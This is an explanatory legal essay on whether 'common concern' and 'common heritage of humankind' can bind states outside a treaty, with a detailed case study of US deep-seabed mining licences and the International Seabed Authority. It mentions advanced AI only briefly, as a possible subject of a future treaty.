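# Common Concern of Humankind: Can It Bind States That Have Not Consented?

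## What does it mean for a state to be bound without its consent?

"Common concern of humankind" is a label in international law for a problem that affects every state and that states have to tackle together, wherever its causes lie. Climate change and biodiversity loss both have this label. An older label, "common heritage of humankind" (earlier texts say "mankind"), applies to places and resources that no state may own, chiefly the deep seabed and the Moon. Both phrases appear in treaties, which a government can decline to join.

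Suppose 150 states conclude a treaty on a global danger that caps a hazardous activity and provides for inspections. One state capable of the activity doesn't join and continues it. The members object that the danger is a common concern of humankind, and the state replies that it never signed the treaty. Similar disputes already exist over greenhouse gases and over plans for seabed mining by the United States, which never joined the law of the sea convention. The same dispute would arise over advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors, whose failure or misuse could cause harm across borders) if a state able to build such systems stayed outside an agreement on their risks.

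The state outside the treaty is right that the treaty does not bind it. Whether other international law binds it depends on which rules apply to a state without its signature, and on how much the label "common concern of humankind" can add to them.

### Treaties and the states outside them

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules on treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. A "third state" is one that is not a party to the treaty, either because it never joined or because it has left. The rule is older than the convention. In 1928 the arbitrator Max Huber, deciding whether the island of Palmas belonged to the United States or the Netherlands, held that treaties in which other powers had recognised Spain's sovereignty over the Philippines could not bind the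 Netherlands. The rule's age matters because the convention is itself a treaty, with 119 parties on the United Nations list, and states outside it have to rely on the same rule from another source.

Under article 35, a state that is not party to a treaty takes on a duty from it only if the parties meant the provision to create that duty and the state "expressly accepts that obligation in writing". The requirements for rights are looser. Under article 36, the parties may grant a right to a state outside the treaty, and the law presumes that the state agrees until it indicates otherwise, so silence is enough for it to gain a right but not to take on a duty.

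A treaty alone cannot bind an outside state without its consent, but Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule binds that state as customary law. The treaty then records the rule, while the outside state's obligation comes from custom. Article 43 applies the same reasoning to a state that withdraws from a treaty. Withdrawal ends the state's future duties under the treaty, but the state still owes any duty that it has independently of the treaty.

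### How custom forms

Custom is the main source of such independent duties, but there are others. General principles of law are ideas common to the world's legal systems, such as good faith, and courts use them mostly to fill gaps. Peremptory norms (*jus cogens*) are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exception, such as the ban on genocide, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. The International Law Commission (2022), a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to codify international law, has asked the Assembly to take note of its conclusions on how to identify such norms. Binding decisions of the Security Council oblige every UN member, because each agreed to this when it joined. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council is a poor tool against a powerful outsider.

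The same commission set out the accepted method for identifying custom in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule exists where there is a general practice among states and states accept that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Each element needs its own evidence. For example, states regularly roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but this is not a customary rule because nobody thinks the law requires it. The commission likewise calls it "mere aspiration" to believe that something ought to be law when no practice supports it.

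Practice includes what states say as well as what they do: statutes, court judgments, diplomatic protests, even deliberate inaction. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, though not universal. There is no minimum period, but some time must pass. The commission also calls it indispensable to consider the practice of "specially affected States", those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. For a rule on navigation, these are coastal states and the states whose flags the ships fly. The commission adds that the phrase does not refer to how powerful a state is.

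This weakens the evidence from the 150 members in the example. If only five states can carry on the hazardous activity, the restraint of states that could never have attempted it proves little, and the conduct of the five weighs heavily. But states that would suffer the harm are also among those most likely to be concerned, so the conduct of the five alone does not settle the matter.

Acceptance as law is even harder to prove where a treaty exists. Members that keep to the cap are doing what the treaty requires, so their compliance is no evidence that they would feel obliged without it. According to the United Nations commentary, the telling evidence is how members treat non-members, and how non-members behave towards members and one another. As more states join, fewer remain outside to provide that evidence. Yet the commission also regards near-universal membership as a strong sign that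 a treaty's rules reflect custom. Both points seem right, but they conflict when only one state remains outside the treaty.

A treaty rule can match custom because it restated an existing custom, because the negotiations settled one that was emerging, or because states later adopted the treaty rule as general law. The commission warns against finding the third too readily. It relies on the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969, in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, first asked whether the provision was of a kind that could be a general rule. The Court then required practice "both extensive and virtually uniform", including that of the specially affected states. A flat prohibition might pass the first test, but a clause that sets up an inspectorate and divides its costs could hardly do so, however many states signed it. The outsider in the example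 might therefore become bound by the prohibition without having to admit inspectors.

### The persistent objector and the dispute over consent

Custom normally binds every state, but a persistent objector, a state that objected to a rule while it was forming and has kept objecting, may claim exemption from it. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and repeat it when silence would suggest that it had given up. It must also prove that it has done all this. An objection that begins after the rule has formed does not exempt the state. The commission uses the example of states that opposed the emerging rule allowing a territorial sea of twelve miles, preferring three, four or six, to show that an objector may want to block a rule altogether or only to escape it. If enough states object, the rule never comes into being.

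A state that declines to sign a treaty has not thereby objected to a customary rule with the same content, because it may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the treaty's central rule, such as the inspections, the cost or the voting arrangements. To avoid being bound by the customary rule, the state would have to reject the rule itself, publicly and early.

Voluntarists hold that custom rests on consent. In their view, states make custom by tacit agreement, and a persistent objector is a state that refused to agree. The legal treatment of silence is consistent with this view, since a state's failure to react can count as acceptance if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond, and faced a situation that called for a response. Objectivists hold that custom binds states because it is the law of their community, whatever any one of them thinks of it. The commission quotes a remark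 by the Court that supports this view, that customary rules "must have equal force for all members of the international community". Nobody has to show that every state accepted a rule, and no state may withdraw from one once it exists. New states are also bound by existing custom, though they had no say in its formation.

The commission did not settle the point. In the United Nations record of one of its debates, a member disagrees with a colleague who reads the whole set of conclusions as voluntarist, and calls the approach pragmatic. The legal philosopher Samantha Besson argues in *Community Interests in International Law* that consent cannot be what makes any international law valid, including treaties, because the rule that states must keep their treaties does not itself rest on consent. But she also argues that consent gives the people of each democratic state an equal voice in making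 the law, and that a duty imposed without it lacks democratic legitimacy even if the duty is otherwise justified. Starrenburg (2024), in *Striking a balance between local and global interests*, reports that many other writers still see state consent as the organising principle of international law, even where that law protects interests common to all.

The theory changes little in most disputes, because most lawyers in either camp would hold a silent state to the rule and exempt one that objected in time and kept objecting. The camps disagree about states that had no real occasion to speak because they were new, had few lawyers, or did not yet have the technology in question. Calling their silence "consent" stretches the word a good deal, so in that sense at least, custom can bind a state that never agreed to it.

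### To whom a duty is owed

A second body of law is often confused with this one. Belgium sued Spain over the bankruptcy of Barcelona Traction, a power company incorporated in Canada whose shareholders were, by Belgium's account, mostly Belgian. Spain replied that Belgium had no right to bring a claim for wrongs to a Canadian company. The International Court of Justice (1970) drew a distinction between two kinds of duty that is still in use. A state owes some duties to another state, such as the duty to treat that state's citizens properly, and a claimant has to show that the duty was owed to it. Belgium's claim, which failed, concerned a duty of this kind. A state owes other duties to the international community as a whole, and every state has a legal interest in these because of the importance of the rights involved. The Court called them obligations *erga omnes*, "towards all", and gave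 as examples the duties that follow from the outlawing of aggression and genocide and from the protection of people against slavery and racial discrimination.

The distinction concerns who may complain. The judges took the ban on genocide as existing law and then described which states may insist on it. They did not derive the ban from its being owed to everyone. Besson distinguishes a duty *omnium*, which all states bear, from a duty *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all. The two often coincide, but they need not. Under many treaties, a party owes its duties to all the other parties (*erga omnes partes*), and any of them may complain of a breach. A non-party neither owes these duties nor may demand their performance.

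In its 1970 judgment, the Court described duties towards the whole community as "the concern of all States". It reasoned that every state has an interest in these duties because of their importance. The phrase sounds very like a common concern of humankind, but the judgment contains no argument that a duty exists because a problem concerns everyone, so that claim needs separate support.

Even the right to complain is not fully settled. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow an uninjured state to invoke another state's responsibility for breaching a duty owed to the international community as a whole. Starrenburg points out that the International Court of Justice has yet to accept expressly that an uninjured state may sue over such a duty when it does not come from a treaty. The successful cases, including Belgium's against Senegal over torture and The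 Gambia's against Myanmar over genocide, relied on treaties that both states had joined. No such case has yet succeeded against a state that had not joined the relevant treaty.

### Duties that no court can hear

Even if the duty exists and every state may complain of its breach, there may be no court that can hear the complaint. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and accepting jurisdiction is separate from consenting to the rule.

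The *East Timor* case shows the difference best. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia to explore and exploit the seabed between Australia and East Timor, a former Portuguese territory that Indonesia had taken over. Portugal sued Australia in the International Court of Justice. Both states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, but Indonesia had not. Portugal argued that the East Timorese had a right to self-determination against all states, so Portugal could require Australia to respect that right whatever Indonesia had done. The Court (1995) called Portugal's description of the right "irreproachable" but declined to decide the case, because it would first have had to judge whether Indonesia could lawfully make the treaty, and Indonesia was not a party to the case.

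The Court did not hold that Australia or Indonesia had acted lawfully, and whatever duties they had stayed in place. If a state is bound but no court has jurisdiction over it, its breach is still unlawful, and other states may say so and demand that it stop. In some circumstances they may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that the law permits, within limits, to bring a breach to an end. These consequences are fairly modest, and how much they matter depends on the state.

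### Preambles, resolutions and advisory opinions

"Common concern" appears mainly in treaty preambles, the recitals before the numbered articles. Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention, a preamble is part of the context for interpreting the treaty, so it can support reading a vague article as imposing a stricter duty. It does not ordinarily impose a duty of its own, and using it to interpret the treaty does not bind states outside the treaty. Preambles have had more effect on which states may bring a claim. When the Court allowed Belgium to sue Senegal in 2012, it inferred the parties' common interest from the purpose of the torture convention, as expressed in the preamble, and did not require Belgium to prove a special interest.

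Nearly every state takes part in UN General Assembly resolutions, including states outside a given treaty. These resolutions are normally not binding, and under the United Nations conclusions on custom, a vote cannot immediately create a customary rule. A resolution can be evidence that states accept something as law, particularly if it claims to declare existing law. The strength of that evidence depends largely on the resolution's wording, the explanations governments gave when they voted, and how many voted against or abstained. If a resolution called AI risk a common concern and the main AI powers abstained, it would be weak evidence that those powers had accepted anything as law.

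In *East Timor*, Portugal argued that because the General Assembly and the Security Council had called it the territory's "administering Power", other states had to deal only with Portugal. The International Court of Justice would not infer such a duty from the title alone. It noted that several states had made treaties with Indonesia that could apply to East Timor, without any reservation about the territory, and that neither UN body had reacted when Portugal protested. The parallel with common concern is loose, because the title concerned a territory and not a global problem. But the Court looked at what the resolutions required and how states had behaved, and there is little reason to expect it to give the label "common concern" more weight.

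An advisory opinion is the Court's answer to a legal question from a UN body, with no defendant and no order. It does not bind anyone, though a state can still breach the custom it describes. The commission treats an advisory opinion, like a judgment, as a "subsidiary means" of determining what custom is, with a weight that depends on the quality of the reasoning, the size of the majority and how states receive it. The Court's 2025 opinion on climate change has this status.

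### Common concern and common heritage compared

The two labels sound alike and do quite different things.

| | Common concern of humankind | Common heritage of humankind |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A problem, such as climate change, wherever its causes lie | A place or resource, such as the deep seabed |
| Ownership | Unchanged; states keep sovereignty over their territory and resources | No state may own it or claim sovereignty over it |
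| Benefit sharing | None from the label alone; a particular treaty may provide money or technology for poorer states | Part of the status: the gains are for all |
| Institution | None required; each treaty sets up its own | Common management, which for the seabed is the job of the International Seabed Authority |

Common heritage includes a prohibition on claiming the seabed, so a state that has not consented can tell what it is supposed not to do, whether or not the rule binds it. Common concern is less definite. Besson classes it with responsibilities that are "nondirected and unallocated", meaning that the community has a task, but the concept does not settle how much each state must do or to whom each state answers. She says this only in passing, but it identifies the main difficulty, since a state can hardly breach a duty to do its share when nobody has fixed that share.

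### Three effects a label might have

Governments or lawyers who say that outsiders cannot ignore a matter because it is of common concern may mean any of three things. It helps to consider each meaning separately for every regime, from the seabed to AI.

1. Does the label add a duty? The test is to strike the label out and see whether any obligation disappears with it. If the outsider would owe the same under ordinary custom, such as the duty to take care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states, then custom is doing the work.
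2. Does the label widen the circle of states that may complain? This takes a duty as given. A state that pollutes a river already answers to its downstream neighbour, and the question is whether a state on another continent may object as well.
3. Does the label remove the defence that a matter is purely domestic? Under the UN Charter, the organisation may not intervene in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and governments use the same idea against one another's criticism.

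Human rights provide a good deal of experience with the domestic defence. Starrenburg describes how treaties and UN practice moved a state's treatment of its own people from the sphere of sovereign interest to that of international cooperation. The UN Human Rights Council now reviews the record of every member state, including those that have stayed out of major human rights treaties. Those governments have to answer questions they could once have dismissed, but this does not bind them to the treaties they declined to join. Similarly, a government can lose the argument that its laboratories are a domestic matter without having broken any rule about what happens inside them.

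## Does the common heritage rule for the deep seabed bind states outside the treaty?

The deep seabed is the best available test of whether common heritage can bind a state that stayed out of the treaty. The rule includes a definite prohibition, and more than 170 members belong to the system that applies it. The United States, one of the few countries with the technology to mine the ocean floor, is outside that system and is now processing applications to mine. The dispute is over whether customary international law binds the United States, since hardly anyone argues that the treaty itself does. Common heritage consists of several rules, and each raises a separate dispute because some have a much stronger claim to be custom than others.

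### From Pardo's speech to the 1994 agreement

Polymetallic nodules are lumps of ore that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. The HMS Challenger expedition first found them in 1873. By the 1960s engineers were planning how to collect them, but no treaty settled who was allowed to.

In November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed to the General Assembly that states treat the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind and set up an international agency to hold it in trust for every country. He feared that the few states with the technology would otherwise divide the ocean floor among themselves and station weapons on it. He thought the agency could take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of it for poor countries.

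The UN General Assembly voted separately on a halt to mining and on the common heritage principle. In 1969 it called on states not to exploit the deep seabed until an international regime existed, by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions. The United States voted against. In 1970 the Assembly adopted resolution 2749, a declaration that the seabed and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, that nobody may appropriate them, and that a treaty should set up a regime to govern them. It passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States voted in favour. By the end of 1970 the United States had accepted the principle but rejected a ban on mining before a regime existed, which is close to its position today.

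The treaty came twelve years later, as Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 136 makes the Area (the seabed beyond the limits of any state's jurisdiction) and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Article 137 bars states from claiming sovereignty or sovereign rights over any part of the Area, and bars states, people and companies from appropriating any of it. The parties must refuse to recognise claims that breach these rules. All rights in the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acts on mankind's behalf. Article 153 puts the ISA in control of all mining in the Area. A company needs an ISA contract and the sponsorship of a member state, unless it works with the Enterprise, the ISA's own planned mining arm. The parties agreed in article 311 not to amend the common heritage principle or join any agreement that departs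 from it.

Industrial countries disliked the mining rules far more than the principle. The original Part XI required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and it capped production to protect mines on land. The United States was one of four states to vote against the convention in 1982, and most other industrial states did not join for more than a decade. A 1994 agreement dropped the technology and production rules and gave groups of states on the ISA's governing Council the power to block decisions. Ekaterina Antsygina explains in *The ISA’s Proposed Advisory Opinion and the Obligations of State Parties* that the negotiators had recognised that a regime without the states most likely to mine would struggle. The 1994 agreement prevails where it conflicts with Part XI.

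These concessions brought in Germany, Japan, Britain and France. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but a state cannot join it without also joining the convention, which the Senate has never approved. In July 2026, the ISA's members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up the seat if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), a service that reports on UN environmental talks.

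### The five elements

The common heritage rule for the seabed has five elements. American law contains something similar to most of them in the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which Congress passed in 1980, during the treaty negotiations, so that companies could begin work under American licences.

| Element | Law of the sea convention | American act of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| No appropriation | No state or person may claim or appropriate the Area or its resources | The United States claims no sovereignty over any part of the deep seabed and no ownership of its resources |
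| Peaceful use | Peaceful purposes only | No permit for mining that is likely to lead to armed conflict |
| Benefit sharing | All countries share the gains equitably, with particular regard to developing countries | A tax on recovered minerals was to pay for sharing under a future treaty; it lapsed in 1990 |
| Environmental protection | The ISA must adopt rules to protect the marine environment from mining | A federal agency must assess the environmental effects before it issues a licence or permit |
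| Common management | Mining only under the ISA's control | American licences, with mutual recognition between states that have similar laws |

The similarity in the first four rows is some evidence that the United States accepts the content of common heritage, but a legislature can adopt a policy without thinking that international law requires it.

The convention does not define appropriation. On a narrow reading, a state appropriates the seabed if it claims part of it as territory or property. Antsygina describes a broad reading, on which any exploration or mining outside the ISA's framework is a form of appropriation. André Nollkaemper (2026) takes the broad reading in *Legal Opinion on the application of Article 137 UNCLOS*, which he wrote for Greenpeace's Dutch branch. The United States can license mines and still comply with the rule on the narrow reading, but not on the broad one.

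Benefit sharing has a different weakness, because the ISA's own members have not yet agreed how to do it. They are still choosing between paying money directly to states and running a fund to which states would apply. Until they settle who would receive what, it is hard to see how custom could oblige a non-party to share its profits. There may not be much to share, either. The campaign group Oceans North told the ISA Council in July 2026 that in a peak year seabed mining could cost producers on land $1.9 billion, far more than the ISA would earn.

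### American licences for the international seabed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14285 on 24 April 2025. It directed federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, both on the US continental shelf and in the Area. The order relied on the 1980 act for permits in the Area, though no company had ever mined under that act. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the act, had issued four exploration licences in 1984 and no new ones in the following decades.

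The leading applicant is The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with two subsidiaries that hold ISA exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In March 2025 it announced that another subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply for mining permits under the American act. The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026), an August press release, announced the official notice of an application for both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. NOAA also certified an exploration application from the company, the first such step under the act since Trump returned to office. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), two conservation groups sued over this on 30 September because the agency had not released any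 of the supporting studies to the public.

On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on the licence and the permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December. Other companies have followed the same route, and The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reported that the areas they have claimed are about as large as those under ISA licence.

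The seabed leases that the US government auctioned on 19 November belong to a separate dispute. They cover about 127,500 square kilometres off American Samoa. Common heritage does not apply there because the seabed is within US jurisdiction, as Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) notes.

Leticia Carvalho, the ISA's Secretary-General, told the Council in March 2025 that any unilateral action would violate international law. China and the European Union objected that the American policy unlawfully bypasses Part XI. Thirty-nine ISA members, and the African Group on behalf of 49 countries, said that the ISA alone has authority over the Area. At the ISA's session in July 2026, France said that any activity outside the ISA's framework is contrary to international law. Russia urged the United States to join the convention and to stop creating parallel mechanisms.

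The American delegate replied that the seabed regime is "contractual in character" and so binds only the states that joined it, and that the older freedom of the high seas remains unchanged. The delegation added that the United States had not approved any application so far.

### The case for a rule that binds everyone

Those who think common heritage binds the United States can point to very wide support. No state opposed resolution 2749. In the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), Carvalho wrote that states have consistently respected the ban on appropriation for more than thirty years. Antsygina adds that many parties have passed laws barring work in the Area without the ISA's involvement.

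They also rely on the United States' own record. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed a treaty under which all nations would regard the resources of the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and that December his government voted for resolution 2749. The article *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* quotes a stated purpose of the 1980 act, which was to encourage a treaty that would give "legal definition" to the principle. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has already accepted "common heritage of mankind" principle in previous agreements* concludes that custom already binds the country. This record is better evidence than the conduct of ISA members under their treaty, because the United States endorsed the principle before the treaty existed. But the words "legal definition" also help the other side, because Congress apparently thought the principle still needed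 a treaty to give it definite content.

The thirty years of respect are weaker evidence than they look. No company has begun commercial mining of the deep seabed, inside or outside the ISA's system, because the technology was immature and the metals were cheaper on land. Leaving nodules alone for those reasons does not show that a state feels a legal duty. When mining looked close in the early 1980s, the states best able to do it did not act as if the ISA's control were already law. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union all passed their own seabed mining laws, and several of them made agreements with the United States to avoid overlapping claims. They treated these laws as temporary and later joined the convention, but their practice became uniform only once a treaty required it.

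Some governments go further and suggest that common heritage is a peremptory norm, from which no state could exempt itself even by objecting from the start. This view has little support. During the treaty negotiations, Chile proposed that states recognise the principle as peremptory, but the conference settled for the promise in article 311, which only the parties make. The International Law Commission's 2022 list of examples of peremptory norms does not include common heritage.

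In *Three Legal Constraints on U.S. Unilateral Deep-Sea Mining*, Antsygina wrongly states that the Council of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) has reaffirmed that common heritage is custom binding on non-parties, and perhaps a peremptory norm. She cites paragraph 36 of the ISA's *Statement of the President on the work of the Council* (2025). The statement is the Council president's account of a two-week meeting, and the paragraph summarises how delegations reacted to The Metals Company's announcement. It is not a Council decision. Antsygina's article on the proposed advisory opinion more accurately credits the view to "some delegations". Their statements are evidence of what those states accept as law, but a formal position of the whole Council would have been much stronger evidence. Carvalho wrote in June 2026 that no international tribunal has expressly declared the principle to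 be custom, and she proposed asking one.

### The case for a freedom to mine

The United States makes two arguments, either of which would be enough. The first is that it never lost its existing freedom to mine the seabed. On the high seas, states may do what the law does not forbid, as long as they have due regard for others. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States joined, gives an open-ended list of such freedoms, including navigation and fishing. When the International Law Commission drafted that text in 1956, it explained that it had left out seabed mining because the activity did not yet have enough practical importance.

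Congress wrote this view into the 1980 act, and President Reagan repeated it in 1983. The American Law Institute takes the same view in its *Restatement* of foreign relations law, an influential private summary. It compares seabed minerals to fish in the high seas, which anyone may take. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* reproduces the passage. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore reports that The Metals Company relies on the same freedom.

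On this view, a licence to mine is compatible with the ban on appropriation. Antsygina cites James Kraska and Rewatkar, who argue that the 1980 act avoids appropriation because the United States claims no sovereignty, ownership or exclusive rights over the seabed. She also cites Rüdiger Wolfrum, a former president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, who holds that whatever part of common heritage is customary law includes no moratorium on mining by individual states.

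The comparison with fish is the weakest part of this argument. Fish reproduce, and a trawler doesn't need sole rights to a patch of water. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so whoever collects them has used them up for everyone else. A mining company will also struggle to raise money unless it knows that nobody else will mine its site. Yet an American licence excludes only other Americans and the nationals of states that have agreed to recognise it, so it gives no protection against, for example, a Chinese company with an ISA contract for the same site. If the United States defended its licence-holder against that company, it would be asserting the kind of exclusive right that it disclaims in the 1980 act.

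If a customary rule against mining outside the ISA did form, the second step is to invoke persistent objection, as Kraska and others do, according to Antsygina. The American record of objection is fairly strong. The United States voted against the moratorium in 1969 and against the convention in 1982. It set out its legal position in the 1980 act, and Reagan restated it in 1983. NOAA extended two of the old exploration licences in 2012 and again in 2017. In June 2025 the American delegation told a meeting of the convention's parties that Part XI does not reflect customary law.

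Between 1994 and 2025, the United States signed the 1994 agreement, spent four years as a provisional member of the ISA, and then attended its meetings as an observer, while presidents of both parties asked the Senate to approve the convention. This conduct makes the US objection less than perfectly persistent, but doesn't invalidate it, because a state that hopes to join a regime has not necessarily accepted that the regime already binds it.

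The content of the United States' objections matters more than their frequency. It has consistently rejected a ban on mining and the ISA's exclusive control, but not the ban on claiming the seabed, which it voted for and wrote into its own statute. It can therefore claim an exemption from the broad reading of non-appropriation, but hardly from the narrow one. The exemption would apply only to the United States, so another non-party that had said nothing while the rule formed could not rely on US objections.

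### Why the ISA's exclusive control may never become custom

Antsygina, a researcher at the Arctic University of Norway, takes a middle position in the August 2026 article on legal constraints. She accepts that four of the five elements have become custom and that the United States cannot credibly claim to be a persistent objector to them. She considers the fifth, exclusive management through the ISA, a different kind of rule.

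She concedes that the usual test for customary law looks satisfied, since most states belong to the ISA and many have accepted its sole authority in statements and laws. But the United States is a specially affected state, so its practice weighs heavily. It helped negotiate both the convention and the 1994 agreement, and it has both the technology and a mining law. Because it is not a member, however, it cannot act as members do by sponsoring an ISA contractor or voting on the mining rules.

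Custom normally presupposes that every state can either follow a practice or depart from it. A state outside the treaty cannot take part in the ISA's work, and the members call its alternative unlawful, so its absence is not evidence of what it accepts as law. Antsygina concludes that a treaty rule cannot become custom if it gives a treaty body exclusive powers and makes the activities of non-members illegal. Otherwise the members could create an institution, bar other states from the activity, and cite the lack of competing practice as proof that everyone had agreed.

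She supports this with two comparisons. Parties have made 98 submissions to the convention's commission of scientists, which reviews states' claims to continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, yet no customary rule obliges a non-party to submit its claim. Similarly, however often parties use the convention's compulsory system for settling disputes, a state that never joined does not become subject to its courts.

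Antsygina acknowledges that neither any tribunal nor the International Law Commission has discussed such a requirement of "equivalent practice", though she finds a hint of it in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. The requirement is attractive for the ISA's positive functions, since custom could not plausibly oblige the United States to pay ISA fees or give it a vote.

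The argument is less convincing for the plain prohibition on mining without the ISA's permission, because a non-party can comply by refusing to license mining. Its companies can also seek ISA contracts with a member state as sponsor. A British subsidiary of the American firm Lockheed Martin obtained an exploration contract this way in 2013, sponsored by Britain. The United States can also join the ISA by joining the convention, so it is not shut out in the way the argument suggests.

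Her conclusion still holds despite these objections, mainly because a simpler argument supports it. An obligation to obey the ISA would mean accepting future rules from a body in which the outsider has no vote. The Council is still negotiating the rules for commercial mining. A state can accept a known prohibition as law by its conduct, but it is much harder to infer that it has accepted whatever an institution later decides. The *North Sea* test leads to a similar result, since a rule that one named organisation issues the permits depends on the treaty that created the organisation.

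Some writers rely on the theory of "objective regimes" instead of custom. Under this theory, some treaties settle the status of a territory for the whole world. *Preventing Unilateral Deep Seabed Mining Activities*, a book chapter on states outside the convention, examines whether Part XI could be such a regime. Humphrey Waldock proposed an article on objective regimes when the International Law Commission was drafting the law of treaties in the 1960s, but the commission dropped it.

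### Duties that do not depend on the ISA's authority

Even if the ISA's control is not custom, the United States is not necessarily free to mine as it likes. Antsygina quotes Waldock for the principle that a state cannot claim the benefits of a legal regime while disclaiming its obligations. That principle alone is unlikely to settle the question, because the United States answers that the freedom to mine predates the regime and does not depend on it. The second part of Antsygina's argument concerns three more specific constraints: due regard, cooperation, and the ISA's standing as a legal person.

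Due regard is the firmest obligation, because the United States accepts it. In the 1980 act, Congress described mining as a freedom subject to "reasonable regard" for other states, and the American delegation told the ISA in July 2026 that the US licensing process respects those states' rights. Due regard requires a state to take other users' interests seriously, but not always to give way to them. This could matter for sites the ISA has reserved. Under the convention, certain applicants must offer the ISA two areas of similar value, and it reserves one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. In July, ISA members complained that applications made outside its system overlap with reserved areas. An American permit for a reserved site would be harder to reconcile with due regard than a permit for unclaimed seabed.

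The duty to cooperate has a useful precedent in fishing. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that Britain and Iceland had to negotiate over fish stocks that both were exploiting, with regard for each other's rights and for conservation. By analogy, a state that wants to mine the Area would have to consult the states whose interests are at stake and consider their environmental concerns in good faith, but it would not have to join the ISA or accept its terms. The United States can point out that it still attends ISA meetings and says it supports making mining rules there. The duty is too loose for anyone to say confidently whether the United States is cooperating in good faith while it prepares its own permits.

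The legal personality of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) is the weakest argument that the rule binds states outside the treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations could bring a claim against a non-member state, because the vast majority of states had been able to create an organisation that exists in law for all states. If the same is true of the ISA, the United States must recognise that it exists in law, but that does not oblige the United States to follow its decisions.

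### What the members can do

ISA members do not have to settle any of this before they act, because article 137 already gives them duties. They must not recognise a claim to the Area or to minerals recovered outside Part XI. Carvalho proposed putting three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the part of the law of the sea tribunal that hears such cases. Two concern the extent of that duty, and the third asks whether non-appropriation is custom. Antsygina calls this design a "tactical flanking". The Chamber could tell members how they must treat minerals mined under American permits without ruling on whether the permits are legal.

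A broad duty of non-recognition might oblige members to stop their insurers, refiners, metal traders and ports from dealing with the mines. Antsygina thinks this could make mining under the American act commercially unviable. Article 139 might add to the pressure, because it requires each party to ensure that its nationals, and companies under their effective control, comply with Part XI. Read broadly, it would require Canada to take reasonable steps to restrain The Metals Company's American subsidiary. But Antsygina doubts that the drafters meant the article to cover states that have not sponsored a project, and she notes that many legal systems treat a foreign subsidiary as separate from its parent.

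The ISA also has contracts with two of the company's other subsidiaries. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 contractors to ask about possible breaches of their obligations. The two subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which in July told the ISA to explain the procedure behind it and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. The case is still open.

At the July 2026 assembly, the members did not agree to request an advisory opinion. The African Group and Germany supported a request in principle, but Australia said that nobody had considered whether an opinion was necessary, and Brazil thought the draft was not ready to adopt. China wanted to ask more directly whether a non-party breaks international law when it acts unilaterally in the Area. Malta is collecting drafting suggestions for the next session in July 2027, but a permit could well be issued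 before then.

### Prohibitions and institutions

The label "common heritage" might, first, add a duty. Whether it does depends on how one reads non-appropriation. The narrow rule against claiming the ocean floor as territory would probably survive without the label, because the United States accepts that the freedom of the high seas already excludes sovereignty over them. The label would add a duty only if it also forbade taking the minerals, and there is no agreement that it does.

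In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber gave some support to the second effect, widening who can bring a complaint. It said that each party to the convention may be entitled to claim compensation for damage to the environment of the Area, because the duties to protect it are owed to all. The third effect, which concerns the defence that a matter is purely domestic, has no real role here because the Area lies beyond every state's jurisdiction.

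The United States follows much of the convention's substance but refuses to deal with the bodies it created, and not only on the deep seabed. In 2023 it announced the outer limits of its extended continental shelf without making a submission to the convention's commission. It says it followed the convention's rules for measuring the shelf, but Russia refuses to recognise the result, partly because the United States skipped the procedure. States, including those outside the treaty, can each adopt a prohibition or a method of measurement through what they do and say. But an institution's authority involves votes, budgets and future decisions, which only a treaty can provide.

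## Why has common heritage bound so few states in outer space?

The seabed regime combines a ban on appropriation with an institution that controls mining. For outer space, states dealt with the two in separate treaties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation but creates no institution. The Moon Agreement of 1979 repeats the ban, declares the Moon the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up a regime for mining. The United States, Russia and China, the three countries that have launched people into space, all joined the Outer Space Treaty but not the Moon Agreement.

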